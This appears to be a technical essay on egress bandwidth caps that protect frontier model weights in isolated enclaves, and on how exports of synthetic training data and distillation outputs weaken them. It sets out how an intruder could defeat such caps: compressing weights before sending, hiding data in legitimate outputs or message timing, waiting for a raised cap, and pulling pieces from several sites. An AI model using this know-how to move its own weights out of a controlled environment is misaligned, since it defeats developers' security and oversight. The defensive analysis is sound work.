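# Synthetic training data and distillation outputs leaving a cluster that holds model weights

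## Why developers cap outbound data, and what the cap assumes

A large language model is stored as a very long list of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own hardware, train it further and remove whatever safeguards its developer added. Developers of the most capable models therefore try hard to stop anyone copying the weights. One way is to keep them in an isolated part of a computing cluster, called a weight enclave, and put a hard limit, called an egress cap, on how many bytes can leave the enclave in a given time. If the cap is low enough, copying the weights out takes weeks or months, even for an intruder who has taken over every machine inside.

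The cap causes problems when the model in the enclave has to produce a large amount of data. Developers use strong models to write training data for other models, called synthetic data, such as rewritten documents, worked solutions to problems, and records of AI agents carrying out tasks with software tools. Training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher) is called distillation. If the student trains outside the enclave, the data has to cross the boundary that the cap protects, and it carries some of the teacher's ability with it.

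Developers generate data this way mostly for practical reasons. A strong model writes faster and more cheaply than people do, a developer can aim it at cases that ordinary text lacks, and the resulting student can be small enough to run at low cost. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used synthetic data to train separate classifier models that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic sorted uses of its models into prohibited, borderline and clearly permissible ones, then generated prompts and answers of each kind as training data. When someone finds a new way around the safeguards, a model writes many variations on it, and these also become training data for a classifier. In February 2026, Anthropic also listed a group of models that it uses only internally, for narrow purposes such as producing training data.

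### The arithmetic of a cap

Let W be the size of the weights in bytes and r the cap in bytes per day. Copying the weights out then takes at least

W / r days.

*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts the weights of a frontier model at hundreds of gigabytes or more, and Anthropic writes of "multi-terabyte" weights. Sending out two terabytes, for example, would take 27 minutes over a link of 10 gigabits per second, but 100 days under a cap of 20 gigabytes a day.

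This bound requires only that the device enforcing the cap is outside the intruder's control and that every exit passes through that device. It holds even if the intruder has administrator rights on every server in the enclave, has bribed an employee, or planted code years earlier. A device that only counts and delays bytes can be very simple, so engineers can examine it far more thoroughly than they could examine a cluster full of servers.

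The 100-day estimate needs two corrections. First, W should be the size of the smallest version of the weights worth stealing, because an intruder inside the enclave can compress them before sending them out. Rounding each 16-bit number to 4 bits, for instance, loses some quality but cuts the 100 days to 25. The second correction favours the defender, because legitimate traffic uses part of the cap. A thief who wants to stay hidden gets only some fraction f of it, so the time becomes W / (f × r). If f is a tenth, the 25 days become 250.

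### From a blog post to a draft standard

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gave the fullest early statement of the idea in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), though he did not claim to have invented it. He started from the observation that model weights are large, unlike most things people want to protect, such as emails or source code. In the most ambitious version, a developer limits the total data that its inference servers (the machines that run the model) ever send out, so that a thief could not get the weights over the network at all.

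Whether a cap can work depends on how much data the model legitimately has to send. Greenblatt argued that if a company's best model were generating vastly more text than it saw in training, the company would probably do better to spend more on training a better model. The text generated over the model's life should therefore be at most ten or a hundred times the training text, and perhaps much less. Under the Chinchilla scaling rule for dividing computing power between a model's size and its training data, a developer trains on about 20 tokens per weight. A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, and averages about four bytes of plain English. Greenblatt concluded that the model might generate about as many tokens as it has weights.

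If a model generates exactly as many tokens as it trained on, its uncompressed output is forty times the size of its weights, assuming 20 training tokens per weight, four bytes of text per token and the common size of two bytes per weight. This is a problem for the proposal, but Greenblatt allowed for a gap of up to a few orders of magnitude, and most of the post is about closing it. The main suggestion was to put the same weaker model on both sides of the boundary, so that it predicts most of the text and only the corrections have to cross. Greenblatt's optimistic guess was that this would take 0.1 bits per token, which would reduce the output to an eighth of the size of the weights. The developer could also leave users' prompts out of the outgoing traffic, since the outer servers already have them, and keep rejected drafts and reasoning traces (the text a model writes while working towards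 an answer) inside.

These savings suit a chatbot better than a data generator, because a user rarely needs the reasoning trace, but the trace may be the most useful part for a student model. Greenblatt also noted that smaller, cheaper models, which companies train on far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends, generate many more tokens than they have weights, and that upload limits would protect them less well. A developer that wants a lot of data at low cost has good reason to use such a model.

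The argument about f, the thief's share of the flow, is also weaker for training data. Greenblatt expected f to be small because faking a lot of traffic for months would be hard to hide, and smuggling bits of the weights inside real answers tends to spoil the answers, which users would notice. But a large training set has no users to notice spoiled answers, and nobody reads most of it. Another suggestion still applies to training data. The developer can regularly shuffle the order of the neurons, which doesn't change the model's behaviour but means that pieces stolen at different times no longer fit together without extra work.

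Greenblatt, who disclaimed expertise in security, estimated about a 25% chance that the proposal would cheaply ensure that nobody could extract the weights without defeating the data centre's physical security. Greenblatt also estimated about a 60% chance that compressing outputs and restricting uploads would at least be a useful line of defence.

Anthropic introduced a version of the cap in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It described "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" as one of more than 100 new security controls, and as more experimental than the rest. Its reasoning differed from Greenblatt's strongest case. Anthropic expected that the limits would in time become low enough to make it very difficult to remove the weights *before being detected*. On this view, W / r only has to exceed the time it takes to notice a theft and stop it, which is a much easier target than the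 working life of a model. Anthropic gave two other reasons: imposing limits had forced its staff to find out what data was leaving and why, and the limits were a step towards air-gapped networks (networks with no outside connection), if those became necessary.

The intended opponents were criminals, activists, corporate spies and similar groups. Anthropic placed state programmes that specifically target the company out of scope. In February 2026 it still listed egress controls first among its notable protections for weights, claiming only that they make large-scale theft slower and easier to detect. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, early discussions had left the company sceptical in May 2026 that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. But by October it had built prototype environments, without matching physical security, to measure how much isolation would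 reduce productivity. It also planned to deploy inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future".

A much more demanding version exists so far as a draft. Version 0.1 of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out requirements for defending AI systems against the most capable states. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, the top of a scale that the research organisation RAND introduced in 2024. The SL5 Task Force, which produced the draft, aims to give American AI companies the option of reaching that level within three to six months of deciding to, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, budgets of up to $1 billion and years to spend. Their main use case is a company close to automating its own AI research, where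 a model is worth more for its internal work than for what it earns from customers. Generating data for other models is one example of such internal work.

In the draft's design, the whole development network is air-gapped, and the weight enclaves sit inside it as a second layer. Training, inference, fine-tuning, research on the model's internals and anything else that needs direct access to the weights run in an enclave, while experiments and lower-risk models run in the wider network. A thief who gets data out of an enclave therefore still has to get it out of the company's air-gapped network. Synthetic data, however, has to cross the enclave boundary to reach a lower-risk student model. Supplying a student that needs its own enclave is no easier if that enclave is in a different facility, because the draft forbids direct network connections between enclaves.

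The cap appears in control SC-7(10), which requires hardware that limits the outbound rate so that the weights stay inside "even if attempts go undetected". This is closer to Greenblatt's logic than to Anthropic's, since it doesn't depend on an alarm working. The control assumes that the protected models are "substantially larger than required outputs crossing the boundary". Where they are not, "alternative controls are required".

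Thiergart and colleagues do not specify in the control how much larger counts as substantially larger, or what the alternatives would be. They do suggest ways to send less data, such as processing outputs inside the enclave first. The limits are meant to depend on model size and the attacker an organisation expects, and an appendix lists the specific thresholds among the open questions. That is reasonable for a first draft, but a developer with a large flow of synthetic data cannot tell from the standard whether the cap still applies to it.

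### Why one-way links do not settle the matter

Engineers have long had hardware that lets data travel in only one direction, such as an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. Thiergart and colleagues build their standard on general US government controls that mention such mechanisms, and a reader may ask whether they make the cap unnecessary.

One-way links don't replace a cap on outbound data. A link that only lets data into the enclave stops the weights from leaving through it, but it also stops the synthetic data, so a developer that needs the data outside must open another path. A link that only lets data out allows the synthetic data through and prevents anyone from sending commands or malicious code in through it, but it doesn't limit volume. Code already inside can send the weights out at the link's full speed. For the two-terabyte model above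 and a 10-gigabit link, that again takes 27 minutes.

One-way hardware is still useful alongside a cap. Redwood Research suggested making some cables physically inbound-only, because a data centre of this kind may receive far more than it sends. That would leave fewer outbound cables to watch. Greenblatt wanted the outbound cables to be physically incapable of high speeds, with several independent monitors attached through optical splitters. He also warned that a thief might encode information in the timing of messages. These measures make r more trustworthy, but they can't reduce it below the flow the developer needs.

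### Two separate assumptions

If the enclave has to send out D bytes of legitimate data a day, the cap r cannot be lower than D without stopping work. The protection the cap guarantees, W / r days, therefore cannot exceed W / D days, which is the time the legitimate outputs take to add up to the size of the weights. With two terabytes of weights, that limit is 100 days if the required output is 20 gigabytes a day, and four days if it is 500 gigabytes a day. A thief who has to share the capped flow with legitimate outputs will need longer, but the defence then depends on someone noticing when the thief's share grows.

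The **size assumption** is that the outputs which must leave (D) are much smaller than the weights (W). This is the condition in SC-7(10), and a developer can test it by measuring D and W.

The **value assumption** is that protecting the weights protects the abilities worth stealing. Measuring bandwidth can't test this assumption. Thiergart and colleagues list a model's outputs as critical assets because an adversary could use them to distill or reverse engineer the model, but the cap in SC-7(10) is sized to prevent theft of the weights. The cap doesn't protect know-how either. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that the techniques behind a model can leak through low-bandwidth channels such as conversations or a visible screen.

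Either assumption can fail while the other holds. A developer might use a mediocre model to rephrase an enormous collection of web pages inside an enclave that also holds the weights of a much better model. The rephrased pages would be of little use to a thief, but a cap high enough to let them out would also let the better model's weights leave at the same rate. If the better model instead wrote a few thousand excellent solutions to hard research problems, they would fit in a few megabytes and pass under any plausible cap. Exporting them would not make the weights easier to steal, but training on them might give another model some of the better model's abilities.

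Compressing the outputs or moving the student would help the first developer but not the second. Delay is also a better defence for weights than for worked solutions, because half of a weight file generally can't be run, while a thief can start training on half of a collection of solutions the day it arrives.

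## How large the generated data is compared with the weights

Public figures allow a rough test of the size assumption. The size of a model's weights is its number of parameters (individual weights) times the bytes each one occupies, and a text takes up about four bytes per token. The ratio between the two depends heavily on the kind of training data. A few thousand records of an agent at work take up less than a ten-thousandth of the space of a large model, while one of the biggest documented synthetic corpora takes up sixteen times as much space as the same model.

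### Parameters times bytes

The largest models with public weights now have between one and three trillion parameters. *Kimi K3*, the model card from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, lists 2.8 trillion parameters in a four-bit format, which would take up 1.4 TB at half a byte each. The actual download is 1.56 TB, according to Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. It is larger partly because the format adds a shared scaling factor to each block of 32 weights, and presumably also because Moonshot left some layers at higher precision.

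Alibaba's Qwen team has published the weights of Qwen3.8, which has 2.4 trillion parameters. On Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, user dudeman2512's 8-bit conversion, *Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B-FP8*, takes up 2,453 GB, half the size of the 16-bit original. vLLM's guide to running the model, *Qwen3.8 2.4T A95B*, mentions a smaller saved copy of 1.32 tebibytes (1.45 TB). The French company Mistral released a one-trillion-parameter model in October, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026). The table adds three other open models from 2026.

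| Model | Parameters | Size at 16 bits per parameter | Smaller published versions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5.6 TB | 1.56 TB |
| Qwen3.8 | 2.4 trillion | 4.9 TB | 2.45 TB and 1.45 TB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 3.2 TB | |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | 2 TB | |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion | 1.1 TB | |
| Trinity Large | 400 billion | 0.8 TB | |

Companies that keep their weights private rarely disclose their size, though Anthropic has used the description "multi-terabyte". Elon Musk has said that Grok 3 and Grok 4 have 3 trillion parameters and that the planned Grok 5 will have 6 trillion. At four to eight bits per parameter, the weights would take up 1.5 to 3 TB for each of the older models and 3 to 6 TB for Grok 5.

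A model of 2 TB is therefore a fair example, if a slightly small one. It could have a trillion parameters at 16 bits each, like Mistral Large 4, or about 3.6 trillion at Kimi K3's average of 0.56 bytes per parameter. An intruder would much prefer the trillion-parameter model, because rounding its weights to Kimi K3's format would cut the file to about 0.56 TB. Rounding would help the intruder much less if the developer already ran the model at four bits. Moonshot also trained K3 with the rounding in place during the last stages, which helps the model keep its quality.

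### Tokens times four bytes

The number of bytes per token depends on the text and on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. In *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026) compared five tokenizers and measured 4.6 to 4.8 bytes per token on English web pages, 3.5 to 3.7 on reasoning traces, and 3.3 to 4.0 on French. Chinese text gave 1.3 to 1.5 characters per token, or about four bytes, since a Chinese character normally takes three bytes.

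The rule holds almost exactly when averaged over a whole training collection. The model card for Nemotron 3 Ultra (NVIDIA, 2026) lists 53.8 tebibytes of training data for 14.8 trillion tokens, or 4.0 bytes per token. A trillion tokens of text is thus about 4 TB, or perhaps 3.6 TB if all of it is reasoning.

These sizes are for plain, uncompressed text. Compression shrinks the exported data, and including the teacher's logits (its scores for every possible next token) makes it much larger.

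### Datasets from two thousand examples to eight trillion tokens

Developers use generated text in both pretraining and post-training. In pretraining, a model learns language and general knowledge from trillions of tokens. In post-training, it learns from far fewer examples how to answer questions, reason and use tools. NVIDIA publishes an unusually full inventory of the synthetic data it used at both stages.

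NVIDIA mostly reports the size of its post-training datasets as a number of examples, so their size in bytes depends on how long each example is. Sirovatka and colleagues note that reasoning models now write tens to hundreds of thousands of tokens before giving an answer. The table assumes 10,000 tokens per example, the low end of that range. NVIDIA's smallest dataset with a stated size has 2,276 examples of an agent writing code for graphics processors, and its largest has about 2.1 million examples of scientific reasoning.

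Published descriptions of synthetic pretraining datasets give their sizes. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) describes FinePhrase, a corpus Hugging Face made by having a small model rewrite web pages as maths problems, tables, tutorials and lists of questions and answers. It also gives the sizes of earlier corpora, including SYNTH and REWIRE, a set of rewritten low-quality web pages. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists token counts for five sets of synthetic code from NVIDIA. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), an NVIDIA report on a smaller model, describes applying five rewriting prompts to web pages collected between 2013 and 2025, which produced 2.1 trillion new tokens. The largest entry is the data DatologyAI generated for Trinity Large.

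| Dataset | Tokens | Text | Ratio to 2 TB of weights | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent records, graphics code (2,276 examples) | about 23 million | 91 MB | 0.00005 | NVIDIA |
| Legal texts and questions | 4.3 billion | 17 GB | 0.009 | NVIDIA |
| Coding-agent tasks (614,773 examples) | about 6 billion | 25 GB | 0.01 | NVIDIA |
| Scientific reasoning (2,085,600 examples) | about 21 billion | 83 GB | 0.04 | NVIDIA |
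| Competition mathematics | 40 billion | 160 GB | 0.08 | NVIDIA |
| SYNTH | 80 billion | 320 GB | 0.16 | Niklaus and colleagues |
| REWIRE | 400 billion | 1.6 TB | 0.8 | Niklaus and colleagues |
| FinePhrase | 486 billion | 1.9 TB | 1.0 | Niklaus and colleagues |
| NVIDIA synthetic code, five sets | 564 billion | 2.3 TB | 1.1 | *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* |
| NVIDIA rewritten web pages | 2.1 trillion | 8.4 TB | 4.2 | *Nemotron 3 Nano* |
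| DatologyAI data for Trinity Large | over 8 trillion | over 32 TB | over 16 | Sirovatka and colleagues |

Post-training data stays well below the size of the weights. NVIDIA's whole post-training mix for Nemotron 3 Ultra has about 9.8 million examples. At 10,000 tokens each, they would take up roughly 390 GB, a fifth the size of the example model's weights. The total depends heavily on the length of the examples. If the scientific reasoning set averaged 100,000 tokens per example, it alone would take up 830 GB.

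Synthetic pretraining corpora reached the size of the weights some time ago and are now larger. Cosmopedia, an early synthetic corpus from 2024, had 25 billion tokens, or 100 GB. NVIDIA then generated about 2 trillion tokens for the original version of its Nemotron-CC web corpus. DatologyAI's 8 trillion synthetic tokens make up about 40% of the 20-trillion-token mix from which the developers drew Trinity Large's training data. They include about 6.5 trillion tokens of rewritten web text, 1 trillion in languages other than English and 800 billion of code.

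The supply of source text does little to limit this growth, because a model can rewrite the same page many times. *It's All Training* (2026) reports that SYNTH, a workable pretraining corpus of 80 billion tokens, was built from only 50,000 Wikipedia articles, or about 1.6 million tokens per article. SYNTH is also meant to supply all of a model's training text. A developer that trained only on synthetic text at the scale of Nemotron 3 Ultra, which trained on 20 trillion tokens, would have to export 80 TB, forty times the size of the example model.

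Training token counts can overstate how much data crosses an enclave's boundary, because developers often train on the same data more than once but would have to move it across only once. The developers of the German and English model used NVIDIA's 499.5 billion tokens of generated questions and answers twice, and so counted 999 billion training tokens.

### Large models have written the smaller sets

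Few of these corpora would have to come out of an enclave. An enclave protects a developer's best models, and small models generated most of the very large corpora whose generator is known. SmolLM2, which generated FinePhrase, has 1.7 billion parameters. NVIDIA generated its 416 billion tokens of synthetic web text with one model that has 12 billion parameters and another that has 30 billion, of which only 3 billion are active for each token.

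The rest of NVIDIA's inventory follows the same pattern. Among the pretraining sets with a disclosed size, the largest from a model with more than 100 billion parameters is 40 billion tokens (160 GB) of competition mathematics, generated by DeepSeek-R1. Other sets from models of that class include 26 billion tokens of tool use and a few billion tokens of questions and answers modelled on public tests. The pattern isn't certain, because NVIDIA leaves the size of many sets undisclosed, but it makes economic sense. Large models cost more to run, so developers save them for text that small models can't write.

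For plain rewriting, Niklaus and colleagues found no consistent gain from using generators above about a billion parameters to train students of up to 6.2 billion parameters. REWIRE, which used a 70-billion-parameter model, claimed that good rewriting needs a large one. If Niklaus and colleagues are right, a developer can do its bulk rewriting outside the enclave, on a model that needs no protection, and export only the harder material from the enclave.

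A cap on outbound data could not protect the small generators, because a cap high enough to let their output leave would also let their weights leave. At 16 bits per parameter, SmolLM2 takes up 3.4 GB, and the text it wrote for FinePhrase is about 570 times as large. The REWIRE text is about eleven times the size of the model that wrote it. Both models' weights were already public, so they did not need protection from theft.

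The size assumption would fail if a 2 TB model wrote a trillion tokens for use outside its enclave. NVIDIA's inventory suggests that this is not yet common. The combined size of the datasets also matters, because one cap covers everything that leaves. Many of NVIDIA's specialised pretraining sets, in subjects such as science, coding and logic, are small, but together they contain 660 billion tokens, or 2.6 TB.

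### A trillion tokens under a cap

Suppose an enclave holds a model with 2 TB of weights, outbound data is capped at 100 GB a day, and the developer wants to export a corpus of one trillion tokens, or 4 TB. At the full cap, an intruder would need 20 days to copy out the weights, and the developer would need 40 days to export the corpus.

If the team training the student wants the corpus within 10 days, the developer has to raise the cap to 400 GB a day. At that rate the weights could leave in 5 days.

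The same trade-off holds for any corpus. Let W again be the size of the weights. Let D now be the size of everything the developer must export, rather than one day's worth, and let T be the number of days in which it must leave. The lowest workable cap is then D / T bytes a day, and dividing W by it gives

minimum theft time ≤ W × T / D.

In the example this is 2 × 10 / 4 = 5 days. A developer who sets the cap higher than necessary gets less.

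By the same formula, a developer who wants to guarantee P days of protection against theft must spread the export over at least P × D / W days. The ratio D / W is the number of days the developer must wait for each day of guaranteed protection, and the table of datasets gives it for a 2 TB model. For the trillion-token corpus the ratio is 2, so 20 days of protection means waiting 40 days for the data, and 100 days of protection means waiting 200. For FinePhrase the two periods are about equal. With 20 days of protection, exporting the competition mathematics would take less than two days, and exporting DatologyAI's corpus would take more than 320.

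An intruder who first rounds the trillion-parameter model's 16-bit weights to Kimi K3's format can copy them out in about 1.4 days instead of 5. Raising the cap only for the ten days of the export doesn't help much either, because an intruder who is already inside can wait until then.

For exports much smaller than the weights, a limit on the total works better than a limit on the rate. The 83 GB of scientific reasoning would cross a 10-gigabit link in about a minute, but a device that closes the exit after 83 GB gives good protection however fast the data leaves. An intruder who replaced every byte of the export with stolen weights would get only 4% of the 2 TB, or 15% by compressing them first. Repeated exports weaken this protection, since about two dozen of this size would total 2 TB. For the trillion-token corpus, the method fails immediately because the permitted total is twice the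 size of the weights.

Very strict caps make even modest exports impractically slow. The post *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* suggests screening outgoing text for anything that doesn't look like natural language, and considers a case where 1 GB a day could leave unscreened. At that rate, two terabytes of weights would take 2,000 days to leave. If all of an enclave's output had to fit within 1 GB a day, the scientific reasoning set would take 83 days to deliver and the trillion-token corpus almost 11 years.

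### How fast a cluster can write

A cap only gets in the way if the cluster can generate text faster than the cap lets it out. With G accelerators (the chips that run the models, usually GPUs), each writing s tokens per second at b bytes per token, the output in bytes per day is

G × s × b × 86,400.

Niklaus and colleagues measured about 9,200 tokens per second on each NVIDIA H100 GPU with the 1.7-billion-parameter model. At four bytes per token, that is 3.2 GB of text per GPU per day. Generating all of FinePhrase took 612 GPU-days, or about six days on 100 GPUs. The table applies the same calculation to the other corpora for which Niklaus and colleagues report generation costs.

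| Corpus | Generator | Tokens per GPU-hour | Text per GPU per day | GPUs needed to fill a cap of 100 GB a day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FinePhrase | SmolLM2, 1.7 billion parameters | 33.1 million | 3.2 GB | about 32 |
| SYNTH | fine-tuned model | 20 million | 1.9 GB | about 52 |
| Cosmopedia | Mixtral 8x7B | under 2.5 million | under 240 MB | over 400 |
| REWIRE | Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | about 1.1 million | about 106 MB | about 950 |

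The speed in the REWIRE row is the closest to what a strong model would reach. At that speed, 950 GPUs would generate just enough data to fill the cap in the example and would finish the trillion tokens in 40 days. Finishing in 10 days would take about 3,800 GPUs. Neither number is large for a leading developer. Sirovatka and colleagues used 2,048 GPUs of a newer and faster type to train Trinity Large, which is well short of the largest models. Ten thousand H100s at REWIRE's speed would generate about 1.1 TB a day. If all of that had to leave the cluster, the cap would have to be so high that 2 TB of weights could also leave in under two days.

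A particular frontier model could be much faster or slower than this. Many recent models use only a small part of their parameters for each token, so a total of two trillion parameters is a poor predictor of speed. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) compares several large open models on the same hardware, with long outputs. NVIDIA's model generated text 5.9 times as fast as GLM-5.1 and 4.8 times as fast as Kimi K2.6, although all three are within a factor of two of each other in total size.

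Some of the text a model writes can also stay inside the enclave. For one set of conversations, NVIDIA had a model write four candidates and kept the best. If the selection happens inside the enclave, three quarters of the text stays there. Even so, the cap is more likely than the supply of accelerators to limit how much data a large developer can export.

### Customer traffic, per company or per data centre

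Discussions of egress caps usually start from the text a company sends to its customers, which is also a useful comparison for synthetic data. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in February 2024 that ChatGPT was generating about 100 billion words a day, or around half a terabyte of plain English. In October 2025 OpenAI was processing about 8.64 trillion tokens a day for software developers, not counting ChatGPT. Google's monthly total doubled from about 500 trillion tokens in May 2025 to about a quadrillion in July.

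The later figures include the models' inputs as well as their outputs, and only the outputs have to leave the cluster. Data from OpenRouter, which routes requests to many companies' models, suggests that outputs are roughly a tenth of the total. On that basis, OpenAI was sending developers about 3.5 TB of text a day, and Google was sending out about 13 TB. The round figure of 1 TB a day for OpenAI, which also appears in these discussions, looks low. It would match OpenAI's count only if outputs were about 3% of the tokens, or if the text were already compressed.

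These totals cover every model a company runs, and much of Google's volume probably comes from small, cheap models whose weights matter less. Redwood Research expected far less outflow, but its estimate was only for a company's most capable model. The totals are so large compared with 2 TB of weights that a cap on outflow looks hopeless, but they overstate how much data a cap would have to allow for the most capable model alone.

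People also disagree about whether to count traffic per company or per data centre. A simple estimate assumes that a whole company sends out 1 TB of text a day and that its model is 1 TB, so a cap can guarantee only that copying out the weights takes at least one day. Critics object that the text leaves from many data centres, each of which can have its own, lower cap. With ten data centres, copying the weights out of one would take at least ten days. Those who expect less from caps reply that traffic grows too fast for this to help for long. If Google's 13 TB a day left from ten data centres (ten is a guess), each would still have sent 1.3 TB a day by July 2025, more than the simple estimate assumed for an entire company.

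The right count depends on how many data centres the intruder can access. The count per data centre applies to an intruder in only one, who is limited by that centre's cap. But every data centre that runs the model holds the same weights, so an intruder with access to all ten can take a different tenth from each at the same time, and the company-wide count applies. Shuffling the neurons differently at each site, a variant of Redwood Research's suggestion, would make those tenths harder to put together. The same reasoning would apply if a developer split the writing of a synthetic corpus among several enclaves. Ten enclaves with caps of 40 GB a day would deliver the 4 TB in 10 days. An intruder would need 50 days to take the weights from one enclave, or 5 days with access to all ten.

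For an enclave that already serves customers, exporting a synthetic corpus only slightly reduces the already weak protection from a cap on outbound data. At a site sending out 1.3 TB a day, the cap cannot guarantee that moving 2 TB of weights out would take much more than a day and a half. Adding 400 GB a day of training data reduces that to about 1.2 days.

The training data matters much more when a model has no customers, as with the models that Anthropic keeps for internal use, or the automated research that the draft SL5 standard is mainly meant for. Without data to export, the cap on such an enclave could be very low, so the exported data largely determines how high the cap must be. The developer also has more control over this flow than over customer traffic. Customers expect an answer within seconds and their requests come in bursts, so their cap must be high enough for the bursts,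 which leaves spare capacity at quiet times that an intruder can use. A corpus can leave at a steady rate just under the cap, and if the student's training is months away, the developer can use a large T.

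## What form the outputs take, and how far they compress

The sizes given so far assume that the teacher's output leaves the enclave as plain text, at about four bytes per token. Some training methods need far more data, such as the teacher's score for every token it could have written. Others need far less, such as a verdict on text that the student wrote. A developer can also compress any of these outputs before they leave. These choices matter at least as much to the size assumption as the number of tokens does.

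### From every score to a few

Plain text records only the token that the teacher chose at each position. To choose it, the teacher computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens it can write, and converts the logits into probabilities. Suppose it gives "large" a probability of 60% and "big" 30%, then writes "large". Training on the logits teaches a student that "big" would also have been a good choice and that almost every other token would have been a bad one, which the text alone doesn't show.

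Full logits take up a lot of space. *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) gives the example of Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba with a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens. At two bytes each, its logits take up 303,872 bytes for every token of text, or about 304 petabytes (304,000 TB) for a trillion tokens. *Sparse Logit Sampling* (Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues, 2025) puts the figure for Meta's Llama 3 at 128 petabytes, which works out at one byte for each entry in a vocabulary of about 128,000. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese model, calls storing full logits "prohibitive, even when spooled to disk".

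DeepSeek's engineers avoid the problem by storing the final hidden state instead of the logits. The hidden state is a list of a few thousand numbers, which the last layer of a language model multiplies by a large fixed matrix to get the logits. Anyone who has the matrix can therefore rebuild the logits from the hidden state. For Qwen3-8B, the hidden state takes up 8,192 bytes, about 1/37 the size of the logits. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using the same technique to send a teacher's output to the machines that train the student.

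This would require the developer to keep a copy of the matrix outside the enclave, even though it is part of the teacher's weights. For Qwen3-8B, the matrix takes up 1.2 GB. Sending out full logits instead would not protect these weights much better. Khanbayov and Kurban point out that other researchers have used the same mathematics to recover a model's output layer just by querying it.

Most developers who distill from logits keep only the highest ones. Each entry then takes about six bytes, because it needs a token number as well as a value. Khanbayov and Kurban found published methods that kept between 10 and 128 entries, or 60 to 768 bytes per token. *Efficient Knowledge Distillation for LLMs* (2026), for instance, describes storing the 100 largest probabilities at each position, which would take about 600 bytes.

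Researchers disagree about how many of the teacher's probabilities a student needs. Anshumann and colleagues trained small models from scratch with a teacher ten times their size. A student given only the teacher's top 12 probabilities predicted text worse than one trained without a teacher, and it needed about 300 to come close to a student given all of them. A short list overstates the probabilities of the tokens on it and omits the rest. To avoid this, they drew 50 tokens at random from the teacher's probabilities at each position and recorded which tokens they drew and how often. Each record held about 12 different tokens on average, at three bytes each, so it took about 36 bytes per position. A student trained on these samples did as well as one trained on the full set.

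In *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation*, Ghita and Desai (2026) did not have this problem with a short list. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on a larger model's top 15 scores for each token, over 906 million tokens of chat with reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the student did as well as one trained on the full vocabulary. The stored scores took about 116 GB, or 128 bytes per token, compared with 275 TB for full logits. A pair of NVIDIA's Nemotron models needed about 131 entries, because with fewer the student failed to write the marker that ends its reasoning. The two studies may disagree because Ghita and Desai began with a finished model and only had to refine it.

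When developers keep only a short list of the teacher's token probabilities, they usually rescale those probabilities to add up to one. Khanbayov and Kurban showed that the comparison with the teacher then doesn't constrain how much probability the student gives to tokens outside the list. In one example they constructed, a student that puts 20% of its probability there and another that puts 60% there both match the teacher perfectly by this measure. In practice the damage was modest, and when the students trained on stored text, it mattered less than the choice of teacher and student.

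Even in the most compact of these records, a corpus of pretraining size is too big to send out under a cap that protects the weights. At 36 bytes per token, a trillion tokens take up 36 TB. Delivering that in 10 days would require a cap of at least 3.6 TB per day, which would let the example model's 2 TB of weights leave in about 13 hours. A post-training set of a billion tokens would take up only 36 GB.

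### When the student writes and the teacher scores

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher only scores it. The student, outside the enclave, answers a problem, and its answer goes in. The teacher reads the answer and computes how likely it would have been to write each token at that point. These probabilities come out as logarithms, one per token. The training program then subtracts the student's own log-probability from the teacher's:

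A = log p(teacher) − log p(student).

If the teacher gave a token 50% and the student gave it 10%, A is about +1.6, and training makes the student more likely to write that token. If the teacher gave it 1% and the student 30%, A is about −3.4, and training makes the token less likely. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) describes two advantages of this method. The feedback identifies which tokens were at fault, and the student trains on the situations its own output leads to. If a student only imitates finished text, its errors can compound after a mistake that the teacher never made.

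The student's text travels into the cluster, where an egress cap does not apply, and the teacher sends back one score per token. At two bytes per score, the outbound flow is half that of plain text, and a cap of 100 GB a day would let the teacher score 50 billion tokens a day. The main constraint is timing, because the student changes as it learns and the teacher has to keep scoring new text throughout training. The developer therefore can't send the data out slowly over the preceding months, as it could with a fixed corpus. The inbound path also gives an intruder a way to send instructions to code already inside the cluster.

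*On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (2026) describes three versions of the comparison between teacher and student. The smallest uses one number per token, and the largest covers the whole vocabulary at every position. The third covers only the tokens to which the student assigns the highest probability. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) used 16 such tokens in its experiments. At two bytes per value, that would mean 32 bytes leaving the cluster per position, since the student's side already has the list of tokens.

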